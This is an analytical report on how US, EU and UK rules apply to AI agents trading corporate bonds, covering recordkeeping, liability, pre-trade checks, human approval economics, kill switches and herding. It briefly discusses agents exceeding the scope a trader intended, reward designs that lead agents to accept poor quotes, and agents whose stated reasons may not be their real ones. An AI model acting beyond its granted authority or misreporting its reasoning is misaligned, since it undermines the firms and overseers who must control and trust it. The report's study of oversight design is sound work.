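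US brokers already have to protect their electronic records in this way. SEC Rule 17a-4 used to require write-once storage, which nobody can alter or erase. According to the SEC, brokers can now instead use a system with an audit trail, as long as it can recreate any record that someone modifies or deletes. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) indicates that a firm can probably use one method for some records and the other for the rest. Write-once storage would suit a completed telecom order, while an audit trail would suit the agent's notes because they change all the time.

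The rule requires brokers to keep communications about their "business as such", but it is unclear whether this covers prompts and notes. According to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether an AI prompt or its output qualifies. Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* sets out both sides. The case against coverage is that a prompt may be a command to a machine, like a formula in a spreadsheet, and that some prompts have little to do with a broker's business. The case for coverage is that the prompt goes to an outside company, that FINRA already treats a chatbot's messages to investors as the firm's communications, and that the records would show how the firm made its decisions.

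Diamond and Sheridan mostly discuss a compliance officer who drafts a policy with ChatGPT. The case for keeping prompts is stronger for a broker's trading agent. An instruction to buy $5 million of bonds is clearly about the business, so the remaining question is whether it counts as a communication. The agent's notes fit the rule less well because the agent writes them for itself. But an auditor who had every prompt from Friday without note 12 would not know what caused the telecom purchase.

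The SEC may clarify which communications firms must keep under Rule 17a-4. The rule is back on its agenda for 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *Are recordkeeping rules ripe for updates?*, and the industry group SIFMA has asked for this clarification. Some in the industry hope for lighter rules, so clarification could also mean that firms keep less. Meanwhile, FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

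The EU's AI Act has more explicit logging duties, but they may not apply to AI agents that trade bonds. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires firms to keep those logs for at least six months. Ren and colleagues note that the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading. Six months would also be a short time to keep logs of a bond trade, since the issuer's finances can take years to deteriorate.

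The buyer of the telecom bond is probably an asset manager, and a different US rule applies to its records. Registered investment advisers must keep required records for at least five years, according to InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026). But a fund could hold a ten-year bond until it matures. If the company defaulted in the eighth year, an adviser that had deleted its records after five could no longer establish why its agent had bought the bond.

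## Legal responsibility for trades an agent makes

A complete record shows who did what, but not who has to pay when a trade goes wrong. The telecom agent stayed within every parameter the trader had set when it bought at a spread of 102 basis points, but the fair spread was 112, so the fund overpaid by $37,500. The fund can't recover that money from software, so it has to seek it from the people and companies involved in the trade.

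### Who pays for a bad purchase

| Party | Part in the trade | Usual obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Set the parameters | Answers to the employer, seldom to the fund |
| Asset manager | Invested the fund's money | A bad price alone doesn't prove a breach of duty |
| Dealer | Sold the bond | The buyer accepted its price |
| Venue | Carried the RFQ and the acceptance | It followed the client's instructions |
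| Agent's supplier | Provided the software that chose the bond | Its contract with the asset manager may limit its liability |

The asset manager is the party most likely to be held responsible to the fund for an agent's trades. In the United States, an investment adviser must seek best execution, meaning the most favorable terms reasonably available to the client under the circumstances. Brokers have a similar duty when they handle customers' orders. Both duties require care in making a trade, so a firm can meet them and still get a poor price.

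In this example, the manager would struggle to show that it had looked for a good price, because only one dealer answered, the desk had set no price tolerance, and the spread floor was three days old. The same $37,500 loss would be much easier to defend if four dealers had quoted prices between 100 and 102 and a fresh reference price had also been near 102. Using an agent doesn't remove the duty, because the manager chose the agent and decided what it could do.

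The desk is unlikely to get the trade canceled. US stock exchanges have rules for canceling trades at clearly erroneous prices, but a desk that buys a corporate bond from a dealer depends mostly on the venue's rulebook and the dealer's consent. Ten basis points of spread is only 0.75% of this bond's price, which looks like an ordinary disagreement about its value. A desk that had bought $50 million by mistake would have a stronger case, especially if it called the dealer within minutes.

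The supplier's responsibility is the least settled. On 23 June 2026, a week after LTX launched its agents, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is responsible when retail customers' AI agents trade. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) describes the disclosures that worried them, in which brokerage platforms warned that they may not control, supervise or audit the agents customers connect. The lawmakers also asked whether existing securities law is sufficient, and asked for a reply by 31 July.

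Those platforms can point out that another company made the agent, but LTX supplies both the agent and the venue. A bond desk's contract with LTX should therefore cover each role separately. For instance, if the agent misreads "up to $5 million" as a limit per bond instead of a total, the venue may correctly execute three purchases that together exceed the limit.

### FINRA's guidance on agents

FINRA oversees brokers and dealers, so its rules apply to a dealer that uses an agent or a broker-dealer that runs a venue, but not directly to an asset manager. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, states that FINRA's rules, including Rule 3110, apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

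That report came out on 9 December 2025 and was FINRA's first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise. Three of the risks it lists bear directly on the telecom order:

- Autonomy: the agent acts without a person's validation and approval.
- Scope and authority: it goes beyond what the user intended, for example by buying a second bond from the same company.
- Auditability: its reasoning takes so many steps that nobody can easily trace the outcome.

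FINRA also lists a lack of specialist knowledge and badly designed rewards as risks. An agent rewarded for completing orders might accept poor quotes. FINRA addresses all these risks with suggestions rather than requirements. Firms "may wish to consider" how to track an agent's actions, how to restrict them, and where to have a "human in the loop", meaning a person who oversees the agent's work. A firm that considered where to have human oversight and decided that small trades needed no approval would have followed the suggestion.

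The law firm DLA Piper (2025) took the report to indicate that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or modified quality control testing when firms use generative AI. This interpretation is stronger than FINRA's own wording, and it would apparently let testing replace some oversight. Following it is still sensible for a firm that wants to avoid trouble with its regulator.

FINRA published further observations on 27 January 2026 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). After talking to numerous firms, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described six types of agent that the industry was beginning to explore (*Emerging Trend in GenAI*). One type analyzes market conditions, generates strategies and executes trades "with varying levels of human oversight". Ruppert's disclaimer states that the observations neither create new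 requirements nor reinterpret existing ones, and that firms' existing obligations still apply. A broker therefore can't defend a careless trade by arguing that FINRA has no rule about agents.

FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, makes more specific suggestions, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and "no reach into trading, payment or account-modification systems" (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). By then, a quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

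The last suggestion, read literally, would rule out every agent that can send an RFQ. FINRA may have meant it for agents with other jobs, such as summarizing documents, since in January it had listed trade execution as a type of agent. A broker that gives an agent access to its trading systems should still write down why, because an examiner can now compare that decision with a published suggestion.

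### The SEC's market access rule

The most specific US requirements for checks before a trade are much older than AI agents. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010 because some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which adds up to $720 million of orders in two minutes.

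The rule requires a broker with market access to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an inappropriate price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must also keep unauthorized people off its trading systems and review its controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify the controls annually.

The rule covers both bonds and shares, but only when they trade on an exchange or an alternative trading system (ATS), a venue that matches buyers and sellers without being registered as an exchange. An asset manager is not a broker, so the rule doesn't bind it directly. How the manager reaches the market determines who must run the checks on its orders.

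| How the asset manager trades | Who must run the checks |
|---|---|
| As a direct subscriber to an ATS | The broker-dealer that operates the ATS |
| Through a broker with access to an exchange or ATS | That broker |
| On a platform that is neither an exchange nor an ATS | Nobody, under this rule |

The SEC added the direct-subscriber case after FINRA and others pointed out that such orders would otherwise reach the market without any broker checking them. An RFQ platform could belong in any of the three rows, and one company may run some of its trading methods as an ATS and others outside the ATS. In 2022 the SEC proposed a wider definition of an exchange that would have covered more RFQ systems, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. A client should therefore ask LTX, or any other venue, whether its RFQs take place on an ATS and which company runs the checks.

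Even on an ATS, the rule probably doesn't cover the RFQ itself. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) defines an order as any firm indication of willingness to buy or sell. A dealer's firm quote fits that definition, and so does the client's acceptance. An RFQ commits nobody to trade, so the broker could wait until four dealers have learned of the proposed telecom trade to apply its first check.

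The required checks also serve a different purpose from the trader's parameters. The SEC wanted the checks to limit the broker's own financial exposure and keep erroneous orders out of the market. A broker might reasonably set a price limit of 5% for a bond that seldom trades, so the agent's overpayment of 0.75% would pass. The broker has no reason to know that the trader wanted a spread close to 112.

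An LTX client's parameters can't replace the broker's checks either, because the rule requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control over those checks. The broker may use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer, but must examine the software instead of relying on the supplier's assurances. If LTX's RFQs fall under the rule, each order needs to pass the broker's limits as well as the client's.

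This requirement applies whether or not a human approves the trade. According to the SEC staff, the checks apply equally to an order that a trader types and one that a computer generates. A broker can use manual rather than automated checks only if no electronic system is involved before execution, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person.

### What counts as algorithmic trading in Europe

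The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. Firms that trade this way must follow a detailed technical standard called RTS 6.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, holds that human approval does not keep a desk's agent outside these rules. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) acknowledges that traders at many firms authorize orders before they go out, but concludes that this "does not negate" the algorithm's part in setting their terms. The parameters it lists include whether to start an order, its timing, its price and its quantity.

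Here is how that reading would apply to the telecom order. The briefing doesn't discuss RFQs, so the last three answers are inferences.

| What the agent does | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| Alerts the trader, who decides everything else and trades by hand | No |
| Chooses only which dealers to ask | Unclear |
| Proposes the bond, size and worst acceptable spread, which the trader approves | Yes |
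| Accepts the best quote within the trader's parameters | Almost certainly |

It is unclear whether choosing dealers counts as algorithmic trading, because ESMA excludes software that only routes an order to a venue, and picking four dealers on one venue is similar but not the same. Accepting a quote much more clearly counts, because the agent decides whether and when to trade and determines the price by choosing between quotes. The trader's floor of 100 limits which quotes the agent can accept, but the agent still chooses among them.

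On this reading, ordinary rules-based execution also counts if the software determines at least one parameter. Using a language model doesn't change the classification, but it makes some of the resulting duties harder to meet.

The rules apply directly to some asset managers. ESMA notes that the main duties also cover certain trading venue members and participants that are exempt from authorization as investment firms, and one of the exemptions it cites is for investment funds and their managers. A fund manager that participates directly in an EU venue and lets an agent accept quotes there would therefore probably have to follow RTS 6, whereas a US manager in the same position has no duties under the market access rule.

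The briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026), but MiFID II and RTS 6 are, and national regulators will probably use ESMA's reading when they apply those rules. Britain kept its own version of the rules when it left the EU, and its regulators are free to interpret them differently.

### Testing and controlling someone else's model

RTS 6 requires hard limits on prices, order values, order volumes, the number of messages and repeated automatic trades. A firm must set these limits for each instrument it trades by algorithm, unless it can explain why a particular limit is unnecessary. For an agent that watches 10,000 bonds, that means 10,000 price limits, most of them based on reference prices for bonds that rarely trade. The firm chooses the values, so it could set a price limit of 15 basis points, which would have allowed the purchase at 102.

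ESMA says firms should involve risk and compliance staff in any change to a hard limit. It recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft one, such as retyping the order's details. That would have been an obstacle for the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings with one click. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total when software splits a large order, so an agent can't get around a $5 million limit by buying $1 million six times.

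A firm must also monitor its algorithms in real time. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must do this, and ESMA doesn't consider the head of the trading desk independent. If something goes wrong, the firm can use a kill function to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, but this can't cancel a bond trade once the agent has accepted a quote.

Some of the testing requirements make more sense for fast share trading. A firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If the telecom agent's busiest day had two RFQs, it would pass by handling four. The test doesn't measure whether the agent can tell a cheap bond from one whose issuer has just lost a lawsuit.

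The duty to retest after a material change is more demanding. ESMA's examples include new decision logic, a new data feed, a different supplier and a retrained model. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm whose agent depends on a hosted model therefore needs the supplier to announce every update, and ideally to keep the old version running until the firm has tested the new one.

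The firm can't pass these duties to the supplier. If an EU investment firm buys an algorithm, ESMA holds the firm "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules, even if the supplier is outside the EU. The contract must give the firm access to test documents and records, and the power to suspend the agent without the supplier's consent. The supplier may promise to meet a technical requirement that the firm can't meet itself, but the firm still answers to the regulator if that promise is false.

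Responsibility is harder to assign when an asset manager's agent generates an order and a separate broker executes it. ESMA treats the broker as engaging in algorithmic trading, even though the algorithm belongs to the asset manager. If both firms use algorithms, both have to comply. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* finds it unclear how this would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant it only for outsourced trading. A broker that receives the telecom order may see only a bond, a size and a limit, and not know that a language model chose them. If the broker is still responsible for the algorithm, it will want clients to disclose when they use agents.

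ESMA also expects the firm to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. It bases this on a rule that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. A general account of the agent's inputs, tools and limits might satisfy that rule. ESMA sets no standard for explaining an individual trade, so a firm could hand over the agent's stated reasons without having tested whether they are the real ones.

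### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

Many of the dealers that answer RFQs belong to banks, which have separate regulatory guidance on the risks of relying on models. On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced the version they had used since 2011. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

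A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. It applies to an algorithm that a bank uses to quote the telecom bond at 104, but not to a language model agent that decides which bonds the bank buys for its own inventory. The agent's mistakes could be just as expensive and harder to predict.

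The exclusion has a limited effect because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect banks to use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance, but banks have no common description of what those controls should be for an agent. In the same release, the OCC, one of the three regulators, announced a further joint publication.

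In Britain, the model risk principles that the PRA issued in 2023 define a model broadly enough that its output may be qualitative, so they could cover an agent that writes trade proposals. But the PRA addressed them to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital, so they don't apply to an independent asset manager.

### What the rules require of an approver

None of these texts requires a person to approve each trade.

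| Text | Binding? | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA's 2026 report | Creates no new duties | Consider where to have a person oversee the agent |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Yes, for brokers with market access | Review the automated checks every year and certify them |
| MiFID II and RTS 6 | Yes | Monitor the algorithm live, with an independent risk function |
| ESMA's briefing | No | Take an active step to override a soft limit |
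| SR 26-2 | No, and excludes agents | Have independent experts challenge statistical models |

The binding rules in the United States and Europe rely on automatic limits, testing and monitoring. Human approval appears mostly in guidance, as one option among several. A desk that trades automatically within well-tested limits might therefore comply, but replacing its hard limits with human approval, however careful, could break the rules in both jurisdictions.

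The texts also don't define adequate review of a trade. They set no minimum reading time, no maximum number of proposals per hour and no minimum share of bad trades that approvers must catch. Anthropic's testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands, and a trading desk whose approvers did no better could still claim to have a human in the loop.

The Federal Reserve guidance that excludes agents comes closest to giving a definition. It describes "effective challenge" of a model by people with the expertise to criticize it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organization to get it changed. A trader who built the telecom agent has the expertise to judge its proposals but lacks independence. A junior colleague who handles the approval queue while the trader is at lunch may be independent but have too little standing to refuse an order that a senior portfolio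 manager wants.

Rule 3110 may eventually set a higher standard for brokers in practice, because it requires a supervisory system to be reasonably designed. A broker that planted errors in its approval queue and found that its staff missed most of them would struggle to defend the queue as its main safeguard. Firms therefore have a reason not to test their approvers, since a poor result could become evidence against them. But after a $5 million mistake, a broker that had never tested its approvers would also struggle to explain why it had relied on them.

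## How much bond trading can safely be delegated

Regulators largely let each desk decide which trades its agent can complete without approval. LTX expects its clients to delegate in three stages. At first the agent watches the market and sends alerts, then it launches trades that a trader approves, and eventually it executes trades automatically. According to A-Team Insight, the pace depends on how confident the desk feels, not on technology or regulation.

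### Confidence or measurement

Kwiatkowski expects clients to see the agents work, come to trust them, and then delegate more to them. This offers some protection, since a nervous trader won't switch on automatic execution. But confidence grows easily when errors are rare. If one in twenty of an agent's orders is bad, a desk has a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones in 20 orders. At two orders a week, that is ten weeks without a mistake. The trader may also overlook a bad order, because a bond bought ten basis points too expensively looks like a good purchase if the market then rises.

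Kwiatkowski also told A-Team Insight that transparency and an audit trail should help users become comfortable more quickly. But users might become comfortable even if nobody read the records, so it would be safer to use each stage to collect the evidence needed for the next.

While the agent only sends alerts, the desk can also have it write complete proposals, without sending them to dealers, and ask an experienced trader to judge them. This could produce hundreds of test orders in a month. In the approval stage, the desk can then measure how often dealers answer, how often quotes expire and how many bad orders the approvers catch. Once the results meet a standard it set beforehand, the desk can move one type of order at a time, such as investment-grade purchases below $1 million, to automatic execution. If the vendor changes the model, those orders go back to approval until the desk has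 tested the new one.

*FILS US 2026* (Barnes, 2026) reports some measurable conditions for delegation that traders suggested at an industry summit in Boston in June 2026. Rob Simnick of Invesco mentions liquidity, duration and size as factors that could determine which orders get filled with the trader only monitoring. Daniel Blonshteyn of J.P. Morgan's wealth management business adds accurate prices, without which his desk could not have automated its trading.

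Simnick said that estimates for investment-grade trades of $100 million to $1 billion had been accurate to within a basis point that year. If these trades are lists of many bonds, the estimate for a single bond may be less accurate, because errors on different bonds partly cancel out. For example, if a list has 100 positions of equal size and their errors are unrelated, a typical error of 1 basis point on the whole list is consistent with a typical error of 10 basis points on each bond. A desk should therefore measure the accuracy of its reference prices bond by bond.

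### What an approval is worth

Once a desk has these measurements, it can compare the value of an approval with its cost. Approval pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + *d*

Here *p* is the chance that an order is bad even though it passed the automated checks, *q* is the chance that the approver catches it, and *L* is the loss if nobody catches it. The cost of the approver's attention is *c*, and the expected cost of the delay is *d*.

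For the $5 million telecom order, we take *L* to be the $37,500 lost when the agent bought at an outdated floor. If one order in 200 is bad and the approver catches 40% of those, an approval saves an average of 0.5% × 40% × $37,500 = $75. The approver's attention costs $10. If the delay has a 5% chance of making the bond two basis points more expensive, that adds an average of $375, so the desk would spend $385 to save $75.

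If one order in 20 is bad, the same approval saves $750 and is clearly worth having. Approval breaks even when about 2.6% of orders are bad. To be 95% confident that its agent's error rate is below that level, a desk would need to check about 117 proposals without finding a bad one. That would take more than a year at two trades a week, but perhaps a few weeks with test proposals.

Nearly all the cost in this example comes from the delay, so changing when the trader approves saves far more than getting the trader to read faster. A desk can avoid most of that cost by having the trader approve the RFQ and a range of acceptable results together. If this cuts the chance of losing two basis points from 5% to 1%, the approval costs $85 instead of $385, and it almost pays for itself even when only one order in 200 is bad.

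The formula leaves out the cost of refusing good orders. If the approver refuses 5% of good orders and each refusal costs 0.3 basis points, that adds about $56 per order. The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves, because an approver who sees one bad order in 200 has little reason to stay alert. A desk that measured *q* when the agent was making many mistakes should measure it again later.

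### Why size limits need a different argument

The formula gives only weak support for the idea that larger orders need approval more, because the loss and the cost of delay both grow with the size of the order. Only the $10 cost of attention is fixed. If 0.5% of orders for the telecom bond are bad, approval saves $15 per $1 million but the delay costs $75, so approval costs more than it saves at every size. If 5% are bad, approval saves $150 per $1 million and is worth having on any order above about $133,000. Neither calculation gives a $5 million threshold.

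The better argument for a size limit is that some losses are rare and very large. An agent might buy the bond of a subsidiary that is about to default and lose $1 million. If this happens on one order in 5,000 and the approver catches 40% of such orders, approval saves another $80 per order on average, more than it saves on all the ordinary errors at the 0.5% rate. But a desk would need about 15,000 orders without such a loss to show that the chance is below one in 5,000. Its own trading record will never be long enough to show this, so it has to set its limit by judging how much it can afford to lose.

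Illiquidity is another reason for a limit. A desk that buys $50 million of a bond by mistake will usually have to sell it at a worse price than a desk that bought $5 million. The loss then grows faster than the size of the order, and so does the value of catching the mistake.

A fixed limit can also become outdated. Masaya Okoshi, a trader at Wellington Management, told the Boston summit that $5 million might have been a block trade during the pandemic, while $50 million may be one now. He prefers to treat size as one factor among several. A desk could do this by limiting automatic orders to a share of the bond's recent trading volume, with a dollar maximum as well.

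### Four orders

The table applies the formula to four orders, using invented inputs. The stressed order is for the same $5 million of telecom bonds as before.

| Order | Chance it is bad | Catch rate | Loss | Approval saves | Approval costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 of a liquid investment-grade bond | 0.5% | 40% | $3,750 | $8 | $48 |
| $25 million block | 2% | 60% | $375,000 | $4,500 | $1,975 |
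| $1 million of a seldom-traded high-yield bond | 5% | 50% | $30,000 | $750 | $530 |
| $5 million in a stressed market | 10% | 30% | $187,500 | $5,625 | $7,550 |

The small order should execute automatically. Even if the agent were five times as likely to make a mistake, approval would cost more than it saved. Desks already automate many such orders with fixed rules, so the agent has to be at least as reliable as those rules to be worth using.

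A trader should approve the block, preferably before the RFQ goes out. Traders catch a larger share of errors on orders of this size because they have reason to spend ten minutes reviewing each one. The trader may also decide to call one dealer instead of sending the order to several.

Requiring approval for the high-yield order is expected to save only slightly more than it costs. The agent is more likely to overpay because the bond's reference price is unreliable, but an attractive offer may disappear while the order awaits approval. The table uses a 10% chance of losing half a percent of the price during the wait. At 15%, approval would cost slightly more than it saved. A desk that often trades such bonds should find out how long offers last before deciding whether to require approval.

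In the stressed market, approval costs more than it saves. Automatic execution would lose an average of $18,750 per order, while approval would cost about $20,700, including the bad orders that the approver missed. The formula compares only these two options, but the agent should not trade at all unless the fund gains more than $18,750 by trading that day. If the fund has to sell bonds to repay its own investors, an experienced trader should handle the sale from the start.

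### Withdrawing autonomy in a bad market

A desk that lets its agent trade automatically in calm markets therefore needs a way to stop it when conditions change. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in 2024 that trading algorithms need both internal stop limits and human oversight that includes a kill switch. The internal limits matter more for a fast response, because software can react before a trader notices the problem.

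The limits could work in two steps, with thresholds like these invented ones.

| Signal | Return to approval | Stop the agent's trading |
|---|---|---|
| Average BBB spread since yesterday's close | Moved by 5 basis points | Moved by 15 |
| Dealers answering, out of five | Three | Two or fewer |
| Gap between the best and second-best quotes | 4 basis points | 10 basis points |
| Newest trade or quote behind the reference price | Over 4 hours old | Over a day old, or unknown |

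The software should apply whichever column is stricter and never restore the agent's autonomy by itself. A person should restore it only after checking why the limit was reached and whether any orders are still open. If the software restored autonomy automatically, the agent could gain and lose it all day as spreads moved around a threshold.

Sensitive thresholds cause false alarms. If the average spread typically moves by 3 basis points a day, the first threshold will send orders back to the trader on about one calm day in ten, which is tolerable if the desk has enough traders to handle them. In a real crisis, though, every order would come back at once and the approvers would have less time for each, so the second step stops all trading. The desk can then pick out the few orders that must be executed.

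Many trading systems also have a loss limit, which stops trading after they lose a certain amount. AllPath has one, but it never triggered during the period Zhang covers. With bonds, a loss limit reacts late. If nobody has traded the telecom bond since Tuesday, the agent's purchases may show no loss until Friday. By then, it could have bought several more bonds at the same outdated prices. Missing quotes and old data give an earlier warning.

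### Pressing the kill switch with RFQs outstanding

A trader may also need to stop the agent by hand. On an exchange, a kill function mainly cancels orders waiting in the order book. An RFQ passes through several stages, and the kill function does something different at each.

| The order when the trader presses the switch | What the software should do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket ready | Delete it | Nothing |
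| RFQ sent, no quotes yet | Withdraw the request | Dealers know about the order |
| Quotes received, none accepted | Block acceptance and let them expire | Dealers know, and have priced a trade that won't happen |
| Acceptance sent, no confirmation | Ask the venue whether the trade happened | Possibly, a completed purchase |
| Bond bought, Treasury hedge not yet sold | Pass the hedge to a trader immediately | The purchase |

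Like any hard limit, the switch has to work in the program that sends the orders, not in the model's prompt. If the venue holds an instruction to accept the best quote when the auction ends, the switch must cancel that too. Otherwise, a trader who stops the agent at 10:09:50 may still buy $5 million of bonds when the auction ends ten seconds later.

An unconfirmed acceptance is the most awkward case. If the software wrongly records the trade as failed, a trader may buy the bond again by hand. If it wrongly records the trade as completed, somebody may sell a Treasury to hedge a position that doesn't exist. The screen should show the order as "unknown" until the venue or the dealer confirms what happened, and the desk should have a phone number for both.

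A switch that blocks every order can also leave the fund worse off. If it blocks the Treasury sale after the agent has bought the telecom bond, the fund keeps the interest rate risk. The software shouldn't let a suspect agent complete the hedge, since the agent may have the size wrong. A trader should complete it instead, so one must be available whenever the agent can trade.

Kwiatkowski didn't describe a kill function when A-Team Insight asked him about unexpected trades. A client should ask LTX who can stop an agent, what happens to its open RFQs, and whether the client can test the kill function during an auction.

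### What bond traders are willing to delegate

The traders at the Boston summit were more comfortable with automation than with AI. Blonshteyn said that around 80% of his desk's trading is "zero touch", following rules set beforehand, and that the right level is probably no higher than the mid-80s. The desk handles four times as many trades as before with half the staff. He said somebody is still responsible for each trade but doesn't have to touch it. This is strong evidence that a desk can give up individual approvals, but these trades follow fixed rules, and wealth management orders tend to be small.

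Okoshi was equally positive about rules. Wellington chooses the factors that determine how each order trades, and Okoshi trusts them "a lot more than my own eyeballs". But he said he couldn't look clients in the eye and tell them that ChatGPT had decided how to trade their money. Jason Quinn of Trumid, who chaired the discussion, called the unpredictability of language models a "big risk".

These positions are consistent, because a trader can check a fixed rule in advance but not a model's judgment. Many of the same desks should therefore accept an agent that only writes rules for a person to check, while an agent that judges each purchase afresh would have to perform well in testing before they let it trade on its own.

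Some firms use language models in other parts of the job. Ryan Raymond said that everyone in the front office at Legal & General's asset management business has Claude Code, mainly to build apps and dashboards. Brian Rubin said T. Rowe Price encourages all its staff to experiment. Rubin also made the best case against requiring approval for everything, which is that automation keeps a trader from missing a trade while in a meeting, a case where *d* in the formula is large.

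By October, the companies building the tools and the people using them still disagreed more about emphasis than about what to do next. Kwiatkowski saw no essential difference between an AI agent and a human assistant on the trading desk, 张 reported. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson described AI as a tool that strengthens human decisions without replacing them. Michael Roberts of HSBC wanted experienced traders to stay online in case AI agents got out of control. Izzy Conlin of Tradeweb could not imagine a world without human traders and doubted that dealers and investors would quickly abandon habits built over ten years. The traders in St. Clair's November report expected to keep their jobs for a while.

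Roberts's condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A trader who stays online but no longer makes trades may lose the skill to take over, and a desk that has cut its staff by half has fewer people who can step in. A desk could randomly assign one in ten of the agent's orders to its traders, which would keep them in practice and provide prices to compare with the agent's.

For a single desk, it is reasonable to compare the agent to an assistant, since a firm would also give a new assistant small orders first and raise the limit later. But a hundred desks may well use the same language model, whereas no assistant works for a hundred firms at once.

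### When many agents make the same trade

Barclays warned that as more agents react to the same data and signals, they may act at the same time and cause bursts of volatility, 张 reported. Barclays called this risk theoretical. If several models detected that a company's credit was getting worse, they could all reduce their holdings of its bonds at once and push the price down further.

No approver at a single firm would foresee many firms selling the same bond at once. In an invented example, 40 funds each own $5 million of the telecom bond, and their agents read the same article about a lost lawsuit. Each agent proposes selling the whole position, and each approver sees a modest order with a sensible reason and approves it. Dealers then receive requests to buy $200 million of a bond that normally goes days without a trade.

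Funds that use the same model may also make the same errors at the same time. If each fund's agent misreads one news item in 50 and their errors are unrelated, on average fewer than one of the 40 funds misreads any given item. If they share a model and make identical errors, all 40 misread the same one item in 50. Each desk would measure a 2% error rate in both cases, so it couldn't detect the difference by testing only its own agent.

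Experiments so far have mostly tested whether AI agents copy each other. In a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee repeated a well-known herding experiment, replacing the original financial professionals with language models. Each trader has private information about an asset and can see what others have done. In an information cascade, traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the people's.

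The result depended partly on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee explicitly told the models to maximize profit, the models became more willing to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. They still missed most of those opportunities, and they also made more unprofitable cascade trades. A desk that tells its agent to pursue profit could therefore unintentionally change how the agent responds to other traders.

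*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) also found little herding in a simulated stock market. The researchers told the agents how many others used each trading style and gave half of them a disposition to follow the majority. For three of the four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, this had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the models relied more on the data than on what other agents were doing.

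That independence eases the concern about copying, but it doesn't address Barclays' warning. In the telecom example, none of the 40 agents has information about what the others are doing. They sell together because each responds separately to the same evidence. An agent that monitors data closely may be more likely to join such a selloff than a person who reads the article a day late.

The type of AI also seems to matter. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied language models and Q-learning, a simpler method that learns by trial and error, in games where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. They concluded that the AI's architecture is a "first-order determinant of financial stability". If that holds in real markets, a mix of different systems could be safer than one very good system that everybody uses. None of these experiments involved bonds, and *Agentic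 AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that nobody has tested whether agents herd more under stress, when herding would do the most damage.

In April 2026, the Bank of England told lawmakers that its tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* adds that the work could explore giving agents objectives that take account of public policy. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that the Bank was using simulations to examine which features of an agent's design cause herding. The Bank doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

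Breeden said that relying on a person to approve every agent's action was "unlikely to be realistic" (quoted in Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown (Berchem). By September, the Bank's governor was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

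Such a switch would be harder to build for corporate bonds than for shares, because there is no central exchange to halt and dealers can keep trading by telephone. The switch could also do harm by stopping buyers along with sellers. If half of the agents want to buy the telecom bond after it falls 5%, switching off every agent removes demand that might have steadied the price. The same problem arises if many desks copy the same thresholds for withdrawing autonomy and their agents all stop at once.

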